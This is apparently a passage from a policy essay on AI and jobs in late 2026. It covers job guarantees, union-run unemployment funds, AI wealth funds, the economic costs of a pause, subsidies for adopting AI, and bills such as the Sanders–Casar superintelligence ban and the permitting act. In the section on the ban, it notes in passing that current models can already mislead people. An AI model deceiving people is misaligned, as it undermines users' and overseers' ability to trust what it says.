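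Several proposals would create those jobs. Sperling's programme, which Georgetown University's Economic Dignity Lab develops, includes a part called "Double Dignity Jobs Creation". *The Solution to the AI Catch-22* (Sperling and Waldman, 2026) proposes national service for young people who cannot get their first jobs. Representative Ayanna Pressley has reintroduced a resolution for a federal job guarantee at $25 an hour or more, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). Full-time work would then pay at least $52,000 a year, so many private employers would have to raise their pay to keep staff. Governments can also preserve jobs by regulation. Brookings' *A people first vision for the future of work* recommends licensing and minimum staffing levels in teaching and care.

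A guaranteed job or a basic income makes workers harder to bully because they can afford to leave a bad employer. Neither gives citizens much leverage over a government that could manage without their work. Jobs in which people depend on one another, such as nursing, might preserve a little more of that leverage than jobs a ministry invented to keep people busy.

### Insurance run by unions

Hertel-Fernandez (2026) argues in *Solidarity Insurance for AI* that unemployment benefits should increase workers' power as well as support them financially. Only about one in ten American workers now belongs to a union, down from a third in the mid-twentieth century, and a shrinking share of unemployed people claim benefits.

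Under his plan, workers could choose between their state's unemployment fund and one run by a union or another certified workers' organisation. If they chose the union's fund, their payroll contributions would go there. The fund would pay their benefits if they lost their jobs, and help them retrain and find work. The federal government would add subsidies. People would come into contact with a union when they most needed one, and some would join.

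Experience abroad suggests this could work. Unions have long run unemployment funds in Denmark, Sweden, Finland and Belgium, where union membership is far higher than in the United States. When Sweden made these funds much more expensive in 2007, union membership fell from 77% of employees to 71% in two years. American unions would start from a much weaker position, though, and workers might take the benefits without joining.

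Hertel-Fernandez reports that at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments for and against it. The Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published his article, ran the poll with Blue Rose Research. The idea is still a proposal, because a fund of this kind would need new legislation to replace the state's.

The plan relies on payroll contributions, which shrink when employment falls, so its funds would take in less money just as more people needed them. Federal subsidies could fill the gap, but the government would have to raise that money, and AI companies' profits are an obvious source.

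### When benefits depend on fast AI

In September 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act. According to Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), it would make the companies that gain most from AI pay into a federal trust fund for workers. The presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers endorsed the bill in his collection of supporters' statements, *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill in June to create a public wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies.

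Both bills address the complaint that AI's owners will keep the gains, but they also give people who depend on the money a reason to want AI companies to grow quickly. If Sanders's fund held AI shares, his separate bill to ban superintelligence could shrink the fund by lowering their value.

If a fund paid the public from AI shares, people would have the most to lose from a pause in AI development when AI was powerful enough to make a pause necessary. The payments would be small at first. A fund with $1 trillion in AI shares that paid out 4% a year would give each American about $118. Even if a pause halved the payment, few voters would oppose it over $59. But if AI had taken most jobs and the fund paid everyone $10,000 a year, families would need the money to live, and any politician who proposed slowing AI would be proposing to cut their income.

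A government can reduce the problem by selling the AI shares and buying a wide range of other assets, as Norway does with its oil money. It can also promise benefits in law and pay for them from general taxation, so that payments don't fall when AI companies have a bad year. Neither method removes the conflict completely, since AI might come to account for most tax revenue and most of the stock market.

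### What a pause would cost workers

A pause on training more powerful models would delay AI that can do more people's jobs, but it wouldn't bring back jobs already replaced by AI that was on sale before the pause.

People who build data centres are the most likely to lose work from a pause. Skinner (2026), in *How many jobs do data centers create?*, reports that large centres often need thousands of construction workers but only dozens or a few hundred permanent staff, in some cases less than a tenth of the construction workforce. A halt to construction would therefore eliminate few permanent jobs at any one site, but an electrician who moves from site to site can make a career of temporary jobs. This is one reason unions disagree about data centres.

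The number of these jobs lost would depend on the rules. A limit on training would eliminate fewer than a ban on building data centres, because companies would still need some new centres to run existing models. Governments could also employ electricians on power lines, which the country needs anyway. Without such a plan, one group of workers would lose work under a pause meant to make everyone safer.

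Slower growth would also cost other workers money. Suppose AI would otherwise add half a percentage point a year to US growth. After a three-year pause, the economy would be about 1.5% smaller than without one, or roughly $465 billion a year. If labour kept a 60% share of income, about $280 billion of that would have gone to workers. But if AI were pushing labour's share down quickly, as in the most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios, workers might lose little from the pause or even gain. People often disagree about a pause because they disagree about which of these cases applies.

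### Paying firms to adopt AI

Governments also subsidise the use of AI, hoping to make firms more productive. The subsidies can save jobs at a small manufacturer by helping it compete with a large one, but they can also pay firms to lay off workers they would otherwise have kept.

Suppose an office worker costs $45,000 a year and an AI system that does the same job costs $50,000, including the time someone spends checking its work. The employer keeps the worker because the system costs more. A 20% subsidy lowers the system's cost to $40,000, so the employer now saves $5,000 a year by replacing the worker. Taxpayers spend $10,000 a year to save the employer $5,000, and may also have to pay unemployment benefits.

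Subsidies for tools that assist workers avoid this in principle, but officials can't easily tell which tools those are. In Denmark, most chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks, but another employer might have used it to cut staff. A government could ask for the money back if a firm cuts jobs within, say, two years. Even then, the subsidy would increase AI companies' revenue, some of which pays for more powerful models. People who want AI to develop slowly and people who want jobs to last both have reasons to be wary of these subsidies.

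### The packages in late 2026

These are the main packages, with their status on 5 December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse unless reintroduced.

| Package | Status | Framing |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence | Unveiled in September; not law | Long-horizon |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary commitments since September | Closer to long-horizon |
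| Kelly's trust fund for workers | Bill introduced in September | Near-term |
| Wyden's longer unemployment benefits | Bill introduced in October | Near-term |
| Google DeepMind's economic proposals | Research papers; no bill | Near-term remedies for a long-term change |
| EU AI Act | Law, taking effect in stages | Both |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Law since 3 December | Mainly neither; energy and construction |

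Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence would be permanent, while their pause on the most advanced AI would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that the ban would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

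Companies would have to submit their plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before releasing it. The bill would also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, modify its own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Today's models can already mislead people, so the department would have to decide how much deception would trigger the ban. On a strict reading, the ban could cover products that millions of people use, although Casar insists that the pause wouldn't apply to all AI.

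The bill would help workers indirectly, by delaying systems that could replace more of them. The provisions its sponsors announced include no money for people who have already lost their jobs. The bill is also unlikely to pass soon. The Republicans who controlled Congress had shown little interest in much milder rules, and the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants lawmakers to confront the risks of superintelligence, asked for a "more measured approach".

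Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the White House that they will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters, 2026), so the auditors will start work before the standards are settled. A company that hires and pays its own auditor can replace one that finds too much, so a public body should choose the auditor.

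An earlier draft bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan included audits of four leading AI companies every six months, but it would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Both camps might have supported the audits, but neither wanted them on these terms. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions objected to it. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

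**What AI companies propose.** In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026), two economists at Google DeepMind, judge eleven policies by how well they protect people's welfare, how feasible they are and how well they would hold up in different futures. They also ask how each policy affects people's agency and democracy, which is useful because a generous benefit can leave its recipients with no say over whether it continues.

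A research paper of the same title from the same company, *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 measures with an automated method and recommends starting with a negative income tax, supported by industrial policy. A negative income tax pays people with low earnings and gradually reduces the payment as they earn more. For example, someone with no earnings might get $16,000 and lose 50 cents of it for each dollar earned, so the payment would reach zero at $32,000.

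This negative income tax would prevent destitution but do little about the losses that displaced workers typically suffer. A man whose pay falls from $60,000 to $44,000 would get nothing. Insurance against a drop in earnings would suit him better. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) calculates the cost of one such scheme for workers hit by AI. Google also has an obvious interest in remedies that make job losses easier to bear rather than less frequent, which is a reason to look for what its proposals leave out but not to reject a negative income tax.

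The EU's AI Act deals with both problems. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include loss of control, and report serious incidents. A separate part covers AI that employers use to hire, monitor, promote or dismiss people. Before introducing a high-risk system of this kind, employers will have to tell workers and their representatives.

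The duties for powerful models began to apply in August 2025. Those for workplace systems were due a year later, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). So a law that covers both aims can still serve one of them first. The act also regulates how employers use AI to manage workers, but not whether they replace workers with it. Displaced workers still depend on national unemployment insurance.

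**The permitting law.** In late September, the only AI measure Congress seemed likely to pass before the midterm elections concerned electricity bills, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). After the elections, Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which, despite its name, is mainly about permits for energy and infrastructure. The Senate approved it by 62 votes to 33 and the House by 249 to 176, and President Trump signed it on 3 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

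*Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) describes an act that will speed up permits and narrow environmental reviews for projects such as power lines, solar farms and gas pipelines. The act also gives opponents fewer ways to challenge these projects in court and makes it harder for later administrations to cancel their permits. It isn't chiefly about data centres, but they stand to gain a great deal because a shortage of power is the biggest obstacle to building them.

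In return, large data centres are supposed to pay for their own electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the sponsors, says they could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, $35 billion more than under the old rules (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the act is neither a pure gift to the industry, as its critics say, nor a penalty, as some supporters claim.

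That judgement may not hold for long, because on the day Trump signed the act, the Senate passed an amendment that would exempt data centres used mainly for internet access and communications from some of those costs. *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the environmental law group Earthjustice, which thinks the wording could cover cloud computing and services such as ChatGPT but isn't sure. The House was due to vote on the amendment around 8 December.

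Unions welcomed the act, which should create plenty of work for their members in construction. For office workers, it may mainly make AI available sooner. People worried about superintelligence also object to speeding up AI, since more electricity for data centres means more computing power for training. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) calls the act a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry and says it takes away some of the few powers that local and tribal authorities had to hold technology companies to account.

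Congress could also have asked for more in return for faster power connections, which companies badly wanted. It could have limited them to data centres whose owners accepted independent safety audits and contributed to a fund for displaced workers. That condition would have given both camps something without taking work away from electricians. The sponsors instead asked for lower electricity bills, which many winning candidates had just promised voters.
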